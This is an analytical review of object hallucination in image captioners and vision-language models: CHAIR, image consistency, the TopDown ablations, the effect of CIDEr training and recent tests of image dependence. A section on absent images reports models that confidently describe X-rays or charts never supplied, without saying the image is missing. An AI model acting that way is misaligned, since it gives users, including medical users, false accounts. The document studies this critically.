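Medical questions provide some of the clearest evidence that correctness and image dependence are separate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original and two that had gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, one on medical questions without images and the other on questions with images. Each version answered 400 questions, 100 from each of four collections covering pathology slides, X-rays and other medical pictures. It answered each question once with the right image, once with a plain grey one and once with a random image from the same collection.

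The models had to write out their reasoning before answering. A program searched the reasoning for visual claims, meaning statements about what the image shows that were not already in the question. Zafar and colleagues then counted the responses that contained such a claim even though the answer stayed the same with the random image.

| Version | Accuracy | Answer changed with a random image | Made a visual claim | Made a visual claim, but answer did not change |
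|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 48.2% | 68% | 38% |
| Trained without images | 56.2% | 50.0% | 74% | 40% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 39.8% | 70% | 43% |

The last column is a share of all responses. Among responses with a visual claim, the answer stayed the same in 53% to 61%. The version trained with images had the highest accuracy and the lowest image dependence, though its gain of about two points in accuracy is small for a sample of 400. The contrast was sharper on one collection, PMC-VQA, where training with images raised accuracy from 50% to 57% but reduced the loss from swapping the image from 25 points to 13.

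An unchanged answer does not prove that the model made no use of the image. Many of the questions allow few answers, and a careful reader could answer "yes" for both the right image and a random one. The measure also tracks changes only in the final answer, not in the visual claims. In one published example, the question was whether the liver was normal, and a chest X-ray replaced the abdominal scan. The version trained without images correctly identified the chest X-ray in its reasoning but still reported a normal liver, so the image had affected the reasoning but not the answer. The 38% to 43% are therefore better read as the share of responses in which a visual claim had no demonstrated effect on the answer than as the share in which the model did not use the image.

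Zafar and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.71, presumably across the 12 combinations of model and collection, between that share and the accuracy lost when a random image replaced the right one. The two measures are not fully independent, since both come from the same pairs of answers. Accuracy can fall only when an answer changes, and the share counts only responses whose answers stayed the same. If H is the share of visual claims with unchanged answers, the loss of accuracy cannot exceed 1 − H, so some negative correlation would be likely even if the visual claims were irrelevant.

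Measures of image dependence can also contradict each other. On the radiology collection VQA-RAD, training with images increased the accuracy lost to random images from 9 points to 17, which suggests greater dependence, yet the share of answers that changed fell from 43% to 29%. The accuracy loss could grow while fewer answers changed because a larger share of the changes were from right to wrong.

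### Describing an image that was never supplied

The extreme test of image dependence is to ask about a picture without sending one. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave models 200 such questions in 20 categories, for example about the type of fracture in a chest X-ray. The models, since replaced by newer ones, included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, in more than 60% of cases they confidently described visual details without mentioning that the image was missing. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

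OpenAI ran a similar test, described in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and recorded how often a model still attempted an answer.

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI says that prompts such as "Only output an integer" left no room to point out the missing chart, and that the newer model gave priority to the instruction. This explains only part of the increase, since GPT-5.2 still attempted an answer in 54% of cases when the requirements were lenient, but it does show that such rates partly measure how a model handles instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a broader test, with 500 prompts that refer to something absent, such as an attachment, an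 earlier conversation or the contents of an unfilled template slot. The honest response is to ask for the missing item. A score on this set reflects a model's general attention to missing material more than anything specific to vision.

Many answers given without an image are right, like the lucky guess about the sink. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks without the pictures or videos, and on average the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Some of that accuracy comes from chance. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and, by the published counts, 47.9% without. It kept 63% of its accuracy, but random guessing would score 25%. Counting only accuracy above that level, it kept 45%, which is still a lot for questions meant to require a picture.

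They also trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same collection, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, which chance can't explain. The model can't receive images, so its image dependence is exactly 0, yet it also wrote plausible explanations of what the X-rays showed. So neither accuracy nor a convincing visual explanation is enough to show that a model used the image.

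GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model works in a different mode in each case, though they did not examine its internal states. A researcher who estimates p(w | T) by telling the model that the image is missing may therefore get a different value, and so a different image dependence, than one who removes the image without saying so.

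*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation based on training. If the questions in the training data already predict most of the answers, a model that ignores images can come close to the lowest possible error, and more data of the same kind won't correct this. The formulas above show that, for a model that minimises the usual log loss, the best possible gain from using images equals the divergence D between the true answer distributions with and without the image, averaged over the data. Where that average is near 0, training does almost nothing to make the model use images. The accuracy gained from images ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points across the paper's ten domains. At least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions, and the figure for any single model would be lower.

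The same paper notes that training data never include missing or mismatched images, so models don't learn what to do when an image is missing. It proposes that the model fills the gap with the kind of image its data make likely, and that this is biased towards remarkable images because people tend to collect them. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from absent medical images, heart attacks, melanomas and carcinomas were among the most common answers, which fits this explanation.

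These tests show that a decoder can produce detailed visual language from text alone, but not that it ignores an image when given one, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that it does. In the kitchen example, the prior favoured the sink when there was no image, but adding the image moved most of the probability to the fridge.

### What each kind of evidence can test

In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found a correlation between image consistency and correctness, without measuring image dependence. Studies that compare how much current models' outputs rely on the image measure dependence, but they need CHAIR or a similar count to measure invented objects. Scores based on CLIP measure agreement, and are least informative for the long captions that current models write.

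The most direct test of correctness is to replace a captioner's vision encoder and keep its language decoder. If the captioner then invents fewer objects and nothing else has changed, the new encoder caused the improvement. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal features, test whether the evidence was available to the decoder. They do not measure agreement, dependence or correctness. Removing the image cannot show whether the evidence was available, because the result is much the same whether the decoder ignores good features or the features contain nothing about the object.

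## The 2018 comparison of captioning architectures

In a study presented in 2018 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, Rohrbach and colleagues first compared published captioners of different designs to find out which invented fewer objects. Those captioners differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why, so the researchers then removed components from one design, TopDown, one after another, and computed image consistency and language consistency for each version. Their conclusion about strong visual processing is based on this second experiment.

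### The published captioners

All of these captioners generate captions with LSTM decoders, and most use visual features from ResNet-101. They differ mainly in how the features reach the decoder.

The simplest architecture is FC, which has no attention and is described in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016). It averages the encoder's final layer over the whole image to get a list of 2,048 numbers. The LSTM receives this list only once, before it writes the first word. LRCN, an older design that also lacks attention, supplies the image features again at every word.

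Att2In, also from Rennie and colleagues, keeps a separate list of numbers for each of 196 locations in a 14-by-14 grid. Before each word, it gives the locations weights that add up to 1, and the LSTM receives the weighted average. TopDown, from *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017), divides this work between two LSTMs. At every word, the first receives the previous word, the second LSTM's last output and the unweighted average of the image features, and uses them to compute the weights. The second receives the weighted average and generates the word.

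The last two designs use object detectors. TopDown-BB replaces the grid with boxes around likely objects. Its detector was trained on Visual Genome, a collection of images with detailed labels for objects and their attributes. *Neural Baby Talk* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) takes object names as well as regions from a detector. It writes a sentence with slots, ties each slot to a region of the image, and fills it with the detector's label for that region, changed where necessary to a plural or a more specific word such as "puppy".

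The table gives the results on the standard COCO test set, with CIDEr scores multiplied by 100. Where there are two figures, the second is for a version trained further to maximise CIDEr.

| Captioner | Attention | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | No | 17.7 → 17.7 | 12.6 → 12.9 | 90.8 → 93.0 |
| FC | No | 15.4 → 14.4 | 11.0 → 10.1 | 95.8 → 103.9 |
| Att2In | Yes | 10.8 → 12.2 | 7.9 → 8.4 | 102.0 → 106.7 |
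| TopDown | Yes | 8.4 → 13.6 | 6.1 → 8.8 | 107.6 → 117.2 |
| TopDown-BB | Yes | 8.3 → 10.4 | 5.9 → 6.9 | 113.7 → 120.6 |
| Neural Baby Talk | Yes | 7.4 | 5.4 | 105.1 |
| Baseline with ResNet-152 | No | 10.7 | 7.7 | 100.4 |

With standard training, the four captioners with attention invented an object in 7.4% to 10.8% of captions, compared with 15.4% and 17.7% for FC and LRCN. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that attention gives a captioner a better understanding of the image. However, the baseline in the last row has no attention and did as well as Att2In. Its deeper encoder, ResNet-152, could explain its low rate, but the baseline also comes from a different research group and implementation, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect.

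The test set has 5,000 images, which gives each CHAIRs figure a margin of error of up to about one percentage point. TopDown and TopDown-BB are therefore indistinguishable after standard training, at 8.4% and 8.3%, even though Rohrbach and colleagues describe lower hallucination as a consistent benefit of object boxes. The boxes made a clear difference only after CIDEr training, when the rates were 13.6% for TopDown and 10.4% for TopDown-BB, though here too the implementations differed.

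Neural Baby Talk had the lowest hallucination rate but a lower CIDEr than TopDown-BB. Rohrbach and colleagues think its detector may have helped because it learned from COCO's own object labels. Those labels cover the same 80 classes that CHAIR counts, and CHAIR's synonym list is based on the one Lu and colleagues wrote for Neural Baby Talk, so the test suits this design particularly well. Training may be one reason the model still invents objects. When a reference caption mentions a cat that the detector missed, the model learns "cat" as an ordinary word, not linked to any image region. This probably teaches the decoder that it can name objects the detector has not found.

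### Training for CIDEr

In the extra training, a captioner that has already learned from human captions writes one caption by random sampling and another by always choosing the most probable word. Training then makes the sampled caption's words more probable if it gets the higher CIDEr score, and less probable if it gets the lower one. CIDEr only compares texts with each other, so the reward doesn't directly depend on the picture.

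TopDown's CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, and the share of its captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. Both versions used the same visual features, so the additional errors came from how the decoder had learned to use them. This 5.2-point increase in captions with invented objects is larger than the gap between TopDown and Att2In after standard training.

Some of the rise in CHAIRs may come from captions that name more objects. CHAIRs divided by CHAIRi equals the number of object mentions per caption divided by the number of invented objects per faulty caption. For TopDown, this ratio rose from 1.38 to 1.55. If faulty captions contained as many inventions as before, captions named about 12% more objects, which gave them more chances to be wrong. But CHAIRi, which adjusts for the number of mentions, also rose, from 6.1% to 8.8%.

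CIDEr training affected the other captioners less. FC invented fewer objects, and LRCN's rate hardly changed. Att2In's result depends on the beam size used to choose words. The CIDEr-trained version had a CHAIRs of 12.2% with a beam size of 5, but 10.8% with a beam size of 1, the same as the standard version with a beam size of 5. Rohrbach and colleagues found that every captioner with standard training did worse at smaller beam sizes, so at a beam size of 1 the CIDEr-trained Att2In should have had no more faulty captions than the standard one.

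Adversarial training had the opposite effect. It trains a second network to distinguish the captioner's sentences from human ones, and trains the captioner to produce sentences that the second network classifies as human. It lowered the ResNet-152 baseline's CHAIRs from 10.7% to 8.2% and its CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that invented objects make captions easier to identify as machine-written, so the training discourages them. The ratio used above also fell, from 1.39 to 1.26, so these captions may have named fewer objects as well. Both versions again used the same encoder.

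A high CIDEr score does little to guarantee that a caption has no invented objects. Across TopDown's captions, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of invented objects was 0.185. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.215, for SPICE, another score based on reference captions. Among captions with similar SPICE scores, TopDown had fewer captions with invented objects than FC.

Rohrbach and colleagues also asked people to rate captions from five captioners for 500 images, on a scale from 1 to 5. CIDEr's average correlation with the ratings was 0.282. Adding 1 − CHAIRs to the CIDEr score raised the correlation to 0.321, so the ratings reflected invented objects to some extent, beyond what CIDEr already measured.

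### New combinations of objects

A captioner that relies on which objects usually go together should do worse when a picture breaks the pattern. The robust split tests this. To build it, Lu and colleagues listed the COCO objects mentioned in each image's captions and moved images into the test set, starting with those whose object pairs occur together least often. They kept at least half the examples of every object for training, so the training set covered each object but not the combination. The split has 110,234 images for training, 3,915 for validation and 9,138 for testing.

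| Captioner | CHAIRs, standard split | CHAIRs, robust split | CHAIRi, standard split | CHAIRi, robust split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 15.4% | 21.3% | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Att2In | 10.8% | 14.1% | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| TopDown | 8.4% | 11.3% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| Neural Baby Talk | 7.4% | 6.2% | 5.4% | 4.2% |

The share of faulty captions grew by roughly a third for each of the first three captioners. Attention kept the rate lower on both splits but did little to reduce the relative increase. The new combinations may not account for the whole increase, because the two test sets contain different pictures. Images with rare pairs may be harder to describe regardless of the training data.

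Neural Baby Talk improved, but its detector had access to the robust test images during training, and Rohrbach and colleagues do not consider the comparison completely fair. The improvement fits the idea that accurate detections prevent captioners from inventing objects, even when objects appear in unfamiliar combinations, but it is weak evidence because the images changed along with the quality of the detections.

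In another test, Rohrbach and colleagues trained TopDown on a version of COCO without captioned images of certain objects and tested it on the standard test set. Lu and colleagues list the eight objects usually left out in this design, which include buses, pizzas and zebras. CHAIRs rose from 8.4% to 12.1%, and CHAIRi rose by about three points to 9.1%. This is probably because a captioner trained without captions about zebras tends to call a zebra something else, such as a horse, even when the visual features clearly distinguish the two.

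### TopDown, one component at a time

For the controlled experiment, Rohrbach and colleagues removed parts of TopDown until it matched the FC design. Each version in the table also lacks everything removed from the versions above it. They used a beam size of 1, so the full model's CHAIRi is 7.5% instead of the 6.1% in the earlier comparison.

| Version | Removed at this step | CHAIRi | Change in points | CHAIRs | CIDEr |
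|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TopDown | Nothing | 7.5% | | 10.8% | 103.4 |
| No attention | Learned weights for locations | 9.5% | +2.0 | 14.2% | 99.7 |
| No spatial features | Separate features for each location | 17.8% | +8.3 | 25.7% | 81.3 |
| Single layer | One of the two LSTMs | 18.2% | +0.4 | 25.7% | 80.2 |
| FC | The image at every word after the start | 15.8% | −2.4 | 23.6% | 85.1 |

Without attention, every location gets the same weight, so the decoder receives the same average at every word and cannot concentrate on one part of the picture. Removing attention made the result two points worse, a much smaller change than the next step caused. Rohrbach and colleagues therefore concluded that much of the benefit of attention-based captioners comes from their access to spatial features and not from the attention mechanism.

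The next step is subtler, because the version without attention already averages over the picture. The difference lies in what happens before the averaging. Let v_1 to v_k be the features at the k locations, and let e be a learned transformation that prepares them for the decoder. In simplified form, the decoder receives

full TopDown: a_1 e(v_1) + … + a_k e(v_k), with weights a_1 to a_k that change at every word

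no attention: [e(v_1) + … + e(v_k)] ÷ k

no spatial features: e([v_1 + … + v_k] ÷ k).

Suppose one feature responds to forks and is measured at four locations. A picture with a real fork in one corner has the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, and a picture with faintly fork-like texture everywhere has 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both average 1, so the version without spatial features can't distinguish them by this feature. If e keeps only the amount by which a value exceeds 2, applying it before averaging gives 0.5 for the first picture and 0 for the second. If e were linear (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), the order wouldn't matter and the last two formulas would be equal. The 8.3 points must therefore come from non-linear processing of the separate locations, or from differences in how well the two versions trained. They don't come from knowing where the objects are, since both versions lose that information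 when they average.

Removing one LSTM made no measurable difference. Each version's captions for the 5,000 images included at least 7,000 object mentions, so a gap of 0.4 points is well within the margin of error. However, Rohrbach and colleagues tested this only after removing the spatial features, and a second LSTM may be more useful when there are separate locations to choose between.

The last step goes against the trend. The single-layer version receives the averaged image features at every word, while FC receives them only at the start, yet FC invented fewer objects (15.8%, against 18.2% for the single-layer version). Among the published captioners, LRCN, which also receives the image at every word, did worse than FC too. Rohrbach and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since a captioner with constant access to the image should be less likely to lose information about it. They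 suggest that captioners which receive the image repeatedly, but without spatial detail, may overfit to the visual features, learning accidental patterns in the training pictures.

### Language-like and image-like errors

Rohrbach and colleagues then compared the five versions' errors with the predictions of the image-only classifier and the text-only model. The versions that invented fewer objects tended to make errors in line with the classifier's predictions, while those that invented more tended to make errors in line with the text-only model's. They concluded that captioners that hallucinate less are "better at integrating knowledge from an image into the sentence generation process".

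Rohrbach and colleagues repeated the comparison on the robust split, with newly trained copies of the five versions. Image consistency was lower than on the standard split, and language consistency was similar for all five. They suggest that the new combinations of objects leave every version heavily biased by language. Some of the fall in image consistency may come from the separate classifier outputs for each split. The similar language scores also limit the general claim, because they did not separate the better captioners from the worse ones on this split.

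A third comparison tracked FC during training. Its errors agreed more with the text model early on and more with the classifier towards the end. Rohrbach and colleagues infer that captioners learn to write fluently before they learn to use visual information. They report the direction of the change but no figures. The order is plausible, since a few common phrases are enough to make a caption sound natural, while naming the right objects requires the decoder to link thousands of words to visual features. FC's features came from a network trained beforehand, so the shift happened as the decoder learned, without any improvement in the encoder.

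### How strong is the correlation?

Rohrbach and colleagues show the relation between image consistency and hallucination in a bar chart with five groups of bars for each split. They give no correlation coefficient, and neither does Hendricks, who reproduced the chart in the thesis a year later. One could calculate it from the files that Rohrbach and colleagues released, but even a high coefficient would mean little with only these five versions.

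One problem is that the versions form two clusters. The two with spatial features have a CHAIRi of 7.5% and 9.5%, and the three without have 15.8%, 17.8% and 18.2%. Any score that is higher in the first cluster than in the second will correlate strongly with hallucination, regardless of what happens inside the clusters. These image consistency values are made up to show the effect:

| Version | CHAIRi | Illustrative image consistency |
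|---|---|---|
| Full TopDown | 7.5% | 0.28 |
| No attention | 9.5% | 0.30 |
| FC | 15.8% | 0.19 |
| No spatial features | 17.8% | 0.20 |
| Single layer | 18.2% | 0.21 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.91, but in effect it reflects a single comparison, between captioners with and without spatial features. Within each cluster, contrary to the claim, the versions with higher image consistency invent more objects.

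Having only five versions also limits what a significance test can show. They can be ranked in 120 ways. If image consistency had nothing to do with hallucination and every ranking were equally likely, a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur in 2 of the 120, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.017. If one pair of neighbours is out of order, the p-value rises to 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05, because 10 of the 120 rankings are at least that close to a perfect match or reversal. If the score only separates the two clusters, p is 0.2. Rohrbach and colleagues write that better captioners "tend to" make image-like errors, which does not imply a perfect ranking.

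Even these p-values are too favourable. They were calculated as if the five versions were unrelated, but each version is the previous one with a single part removed, so adjacent versions are likely to score similarly on almost any measure. Each version also has only one file of captions per split. Retraining from a different random starting point could have produced somewhat different rates, and the published results don't show how different. Repeating the training would require the code for the stripped-down versions, which Rohrbach and colleagues offered only on request.

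General caption quality could also explain the link between image consistency and hallucination. CIDEr, SPICE and METEOR (a third score based on reference captions) all rank the five versions in the same order as CHAIRi, with the full model best and the single-layer version worst. Any property that improves with overall quality would therefore correlate with hallucination in this experiment, whether or not it prevents hallucination. The published captioners would have made a better test, since some of them combine a high CIDEr with many invented objects, as TopDown does after CIDEr training. If image consistency had fallen for the CIDEr-trained TopDown, general quality would have been a less likely explanation for the link, but the study reports no consistency scores for that version.

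### One encoder for all five versions

All five versions used features from the same ResNet-101 encoder. They differed in how much of that visual information reached the decoder and how often. So CHAIRi rose from 7.5% to 17.8% without any weakening of the encoder.

The earlier wording, about integrating knowledge from the image into the sentence, is closer to what Rohrbach and colleagues varied than "strong visual processing" is. The latter phrase is broad enough to cover the loss of spatial features, because averaging can destroy evidence about a small object before the decoder can use it. But it also suggests a better encoder, a different remedy about which the five versions provide no evidence.

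In one experiment, Lu and colleagues came closer to testing perfect vision by replacing their detector's output with the correct boxes and labels from COCO's annotators. On the standard split, CIDEr rose only from 107.2 to 108.9. On the robust split, the share of captions that mentioned a new pair of objects rose from 42.4% to 45.7%, so more than half the captions still left out the pair even with the correct labels. Lu and colleagues measured caption quality and missed objects but did not count invented ones. They suspect the gain was small because COCO doesn't mark which word in a caption refers to which box.

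Rohrbach and colleagues included published captioners that used other visual systems, namely ResNet-152 and the two detectors, and these had some of the lowest rates of invented objects. But they reported image consistency only for the stripped-down versions of TopDown, so the study has no such score for any captioner with a different encoder.

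## Whether a higher score means better vision

Rohrbach and colleagues drew their conclusion about vision in a single sentence and hedged it with "frequently" and "suggesting". Written out in full, the argument has two premises and two inferences:

1. Image consistency shows whether a captioner's errors follow the image or the text.
2. Captioners with higher image consistency invent fewer objects.
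3. Therefore, captioners with higher image consistency process the image better.
4. Therefore, strong visual processing prevents captioners from inventing objects.

The premises have some support. The weakest step is inferring better image processing from a high score, because captioners that process images equally well can have very different scores.

### Whether the errors follow the image

An invented object raises image consistency if the classifier gives it a high probability, and classifiers also infer objects from their surroundings. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested this by erasing objects from COCO photographs and filling the gaps with background. For each object, they compared the classifier's score when that object was erased with its scores when something else was erased instead. In one photograph, the score for "keyboard" was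 4.67 after they erased the keyboard and 1.99 when they left the keyboard and erased the monitors.

In 34% of cases, the picture without the object scored higher than at least one picture that contained it. For computer mice the rate was over 90%, although the classifier did well at finding mice in ordinary photographs. This is a strict test, and when Shetty and colleagues instead used the average score of the pictures that contained the object, the overall rate was 24%. Their classifier was also built on a different network from the one used in 2018.

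If the 2018 classifier had the same tendency, it would give a high probability to a mouse that a captioner invented beside a keyboard. The error would be consistent with the image only because the keyboard is visible. Like an error from the language prior, it would come from an association between objects that usually appear together, but one learned from pictures instead of sentences.

Errors can also have more than one source. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, call this problem "source confounding". A captioner's internal signals may strongly support an absent object, but the strength of the support does not show where it comes from. In one of their examples, a captioner invents a "ski" in a skateboarding picture, where poles and the person's movement suggest skiing. In another, it invents "toothbrushes" in a bathroom, mostly because the word fits the text so far.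 They use Bayes' rule to separate the two influences on a word w, given the image I and the text T:

log₂ p(w | I, T) = log₂ p(w | T) + log₂ [p(I | w, T) ÷ p(I | T)].

The first term on the right is the language prior. The second is the image's contribution, which equals the log ratio r(w) that measures image dependence. Both terms affect every word, so dividing errors into visual and language-driven ones is a simplification.

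Researchers can estimate both influences from the captioner itself, without a separate classifier. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) did this for attributes in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, asking, for example, whether a jacket is leather. They recorded how strongly three models favoured "yes" over "no", once with the real image and once with a plain grey one. Across 10,791 answers to questions where "no" was correct, the preference with the grey image barely predicted which answers were wrong (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.18).

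The preference with the real image had correlations of 0.76 to 0.84. These are no evidence of what causes the errors, though Zhang and colleagues take them as evidence that visual signals do. The models answered "yes" exactly when this preference was positive, so the correlation is between a number and its own sign. If a share p of the answers is wrong, that correlation must be about √(3p(1 − p)). The published error rates give 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835, the same values the paper reports.

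The results for individual materials are better evidence. For rubber, paper and leather, the models tended to answer "no" or showed no preference when given a grey image. When shown real images without the material, they wrongly answered "yes" 26% to 44% of the time, and checking for labelling mistakes did not change these rates. The real images must therefore have made the models more likely to answer wrongly. This shows that images can cause errors, at least about attributes, although agreement with a classifier is an uncertain way to identify such errors.

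### Other explanations of the correlation

The evidence that captioners with higher scores invent fewer objects comes from five versions of one captioner, which form two clusters. Even if the correlation held in a larger sample, its causes could have little to do with vision.

One possible cause is that some of a good captioner's apparent errors are labelling mistakes, which are most common for the objects that a classifier is likely to favour. When Neuhaus and Hein rechecked objects that COCO lists as absent, 0.3% of randomly chosen ones were present. Of the objects that often appear with the others in the picture, 2.2% were present and another 7.3% were ambiguous. Such mistakes can make up a large share of a good model's apparent errors. According to *DASH* (2025), POPE's official labels show Google's PaliGemma affirming 137 absent objects, but 25.5% of these were actually present and 22.6%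 were ambiguous.

Accurate models may also make similar mistakes for more general reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, as did models with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

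Both studies concern text questions, so they are only indirect evidence about captioners. But the 2018 captioners and classifier used the same visual features and were trained on the same collection of images, so a captioner that became more accurate for any reason might make errors more like the classifier's.

### Two captioners with equal vision

A simple model shows what happens if these complications are set aside. Suppose that captioners A and B describe the same pictures, and that each error has one of two sources. In a visual error, the image features suggest an object that is not there, and the classifier gives it 0.6. In a language-driven error, the preceding words suggest the object, and the classifier gives it only 0.05. Both captioners make 40 visual errors, but A makes 10 language-driven errors and B makes 110. Their image consistency is

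A: (40 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.05) ÷ 50 = 0.49

B: (40 × 0.6 + 110 × 0.05) ÷ 150 = 0.20.

A has the higher score and invents a third as many objects, which matches the 2018 correlation. But the two captioners misread the image equally often, and A invents fewer objects only because it makes fewer language-driven errors.

If s is the share of a captioner's errors that are visual, the score in this model is 0.05 + 0.55 × s. The score depends on the mix of errors, not their number, so a captioner that halved both kinds of error would invent half as many objects and keep the same score.

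The table adds two versions of A with better vision and a captioner C with worse vision. All three make the same 10 language-driven errors as A.

| Captioner | Visual errors | Language-driven errors | All invented objects | Image consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.49 |
| B | 40 | 110 | 150 | 0.20 |
| A with half its visual errors | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0.42 |
| A with no visual errors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.05 |
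| C | 110 | 10 | 120 | 0.55 |

Without its visual errors, A invents 10 objects, the fewest in the table, but has the lowest score. C has the highest score because it makes visual errors most often. Better vision lowers the score here because it removes the errors that the classifier rates as most plausible, so a larger share of the remaining errors are language-driven.

*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) argues that as vision encoders improve, invented objects increasingly come from conflicts between language priors and the image. If so, newer captioners could invent fewer objects than older ones and still have lower image consistency.

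The direction of the 2018 correlation is therefore a clue to its cause. Among captioners that differ only in language-driven errors, those that invent fewer objects have higher scores, while the opposite is true among captioners that differ only in visual errors. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the captioners that invented fewer objects had higher scores, which suggests that the five they compared differed mainly in language-driven errors. That would make sense, since all five had the same encoder.

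### Words and captioners

In the 2018 correlation, the captioners that invented the fewest objects also had the most image support for the words they did invent. Studies of individual words seem to contradict this. They find that, within a single captioner, the image usually supports invented words less than correct ones.

*Explain and Improve* (2020) found the word-level pattern in older captioners by tracing each word back to the parts of the image that contributed to it. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) found it in a current model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In descriptions of 5,000 COCO images, invented object words depended significantly less on the image than correct ones. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested internal confidence, the measure based on the logit lens. On average over four models, a randomly chosen correct mention had higher internal confidence than a randomly chosen invented one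 78% of the time.

The two comparisons are consistent because they involve different words. Suppose A and B each name 1,000 objects, and the classifier gives the correct ones 0.85 on average.

| Captioner | Correct mentions | Average output for correct mentions | Invented mentions | Average output for invented mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 0.85 | 50 | 0.49 |
| B | 850 | 0.85 | 150 | 0.20 |

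Within each captioner, a low output suggests that the object may be absent. Image consistency excludes correct mentions and compares only the last column, where A has the higher value because fewer of its errors are language-driven. This also makes A's errors harder to find. Flagging every object below 0.5 would catch 110 of B's 150 invented objects, but only 10 of A's 50.

The pattern among a captioner's words can also reverse when captioners are compared, so it can't be used to predict how captioners will differ. In captioner C, in A, and in A without its visual errors, invented objects have lower outputs than correct ones. But among these three, the captioners with lower average outputs for invented objects invent fewer of them.

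*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) describes a similar problem in 1930 US census data on foreign birth and illiteracy. Among individuals the correlation was +0.118, since immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate, but it was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across the country's nine large regions. A correlation between regions depends only on each region's totals, and Robinson pointed out that many different combinations of individuals can produce the same totals. In the captioning example, the sign changes instead because the score leaves out the correct mentions. If it covered all mentions, C would average 0.81, A 0.83, and A without visual errors 0.84, so the average would rise as inventions fell.

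The word-level pattern does not show what causes most inventions either. *Not All Tokens See Equally* takes the lower image dependence of invented words as evidence that they come largely from language priors. But 80% of A's errors are visual, and its invented objects still have an average image dependence of 0.49, well below the 0.85 for correct ones. A lower average is compatible with many mixtures of visual errors and errors from language priors. To estimate the mixture, researchers would need to know the distribution of image dependence among invented words and the values typical of visual errors.

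### In defence of the 2018 conclusion

Rohrbach and colleagues also described the better captioners as better at integrating knowledge from the image into the sentence. The two-source model supports this reading, because A and B receive equally good visual information but the preceding words override it less often in A. The language scores on the standard split are also consistent with this reading.

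Errors that follow the image also suggest that visual information reaches the decoder. A captioner that ignored its image features would be unlikely to invent a particular object mainly in the pictures where the classifier also predicts it. The strength of this evidence depends on how much agreement a captioner could reach without the image. One could estimate this baseline by shuffling the classifier's outputs among pictures of similar scenes. If the captioner's score stayed the same, the agreement would come from the type of scene and the frequency of the objects, not from details of the individual picture.

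A defender of the stronger claim about vision can also question whether A and B have equal vision, because language-driven errors may themselves result from weak vision. Suppose the words "a kitchen with a stove and a" make a sink four times as likely as all other continuations together, so its probability is 0.8. If clear features show that there is no sink and make the odds 20 times lower, the odds fall from 4 to 0.2 and the probability to about 0.17. If the features are too blurred to show whether there is a sink, the odds stay at 4 and the captioner will probably write "sink". This error looks language-driven, but better features would have prevented it.

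An external classifier might not reveal visual detail lost inside the captioner. Imagine a captioner D that makes 40 visual errors, 10 language-driven errors, and 100 further errors because its link to the encoder loses visual detail. If the classifier still has that detail and gives the 100 objects 0.05 each, D's image consistency score is 0.20, the same as B's, even though D needs better visual processing and B needs a decoder that makes better use of what it receives.

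This objection is partly right about the 2018 experiment, in which the versions without separate features for each location invented many more objects. Removing those features was an intervention, so the increase is evidence of a causal effect even without the consistency scores. It supports the claim that a decoder needs detailed visual information, but not the claim that a stronger encoder would have helped.

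### Evidence for the stronger claim

The evidence still supports the claim that, among captioners with the same encoder, those that receive detailed features and use them well while writing tend to invent fewer objects. To support the stronger claim that better recognition by the encoder prevents invented objects, researchers would have to measure recognition separately from resistance to misleading text.

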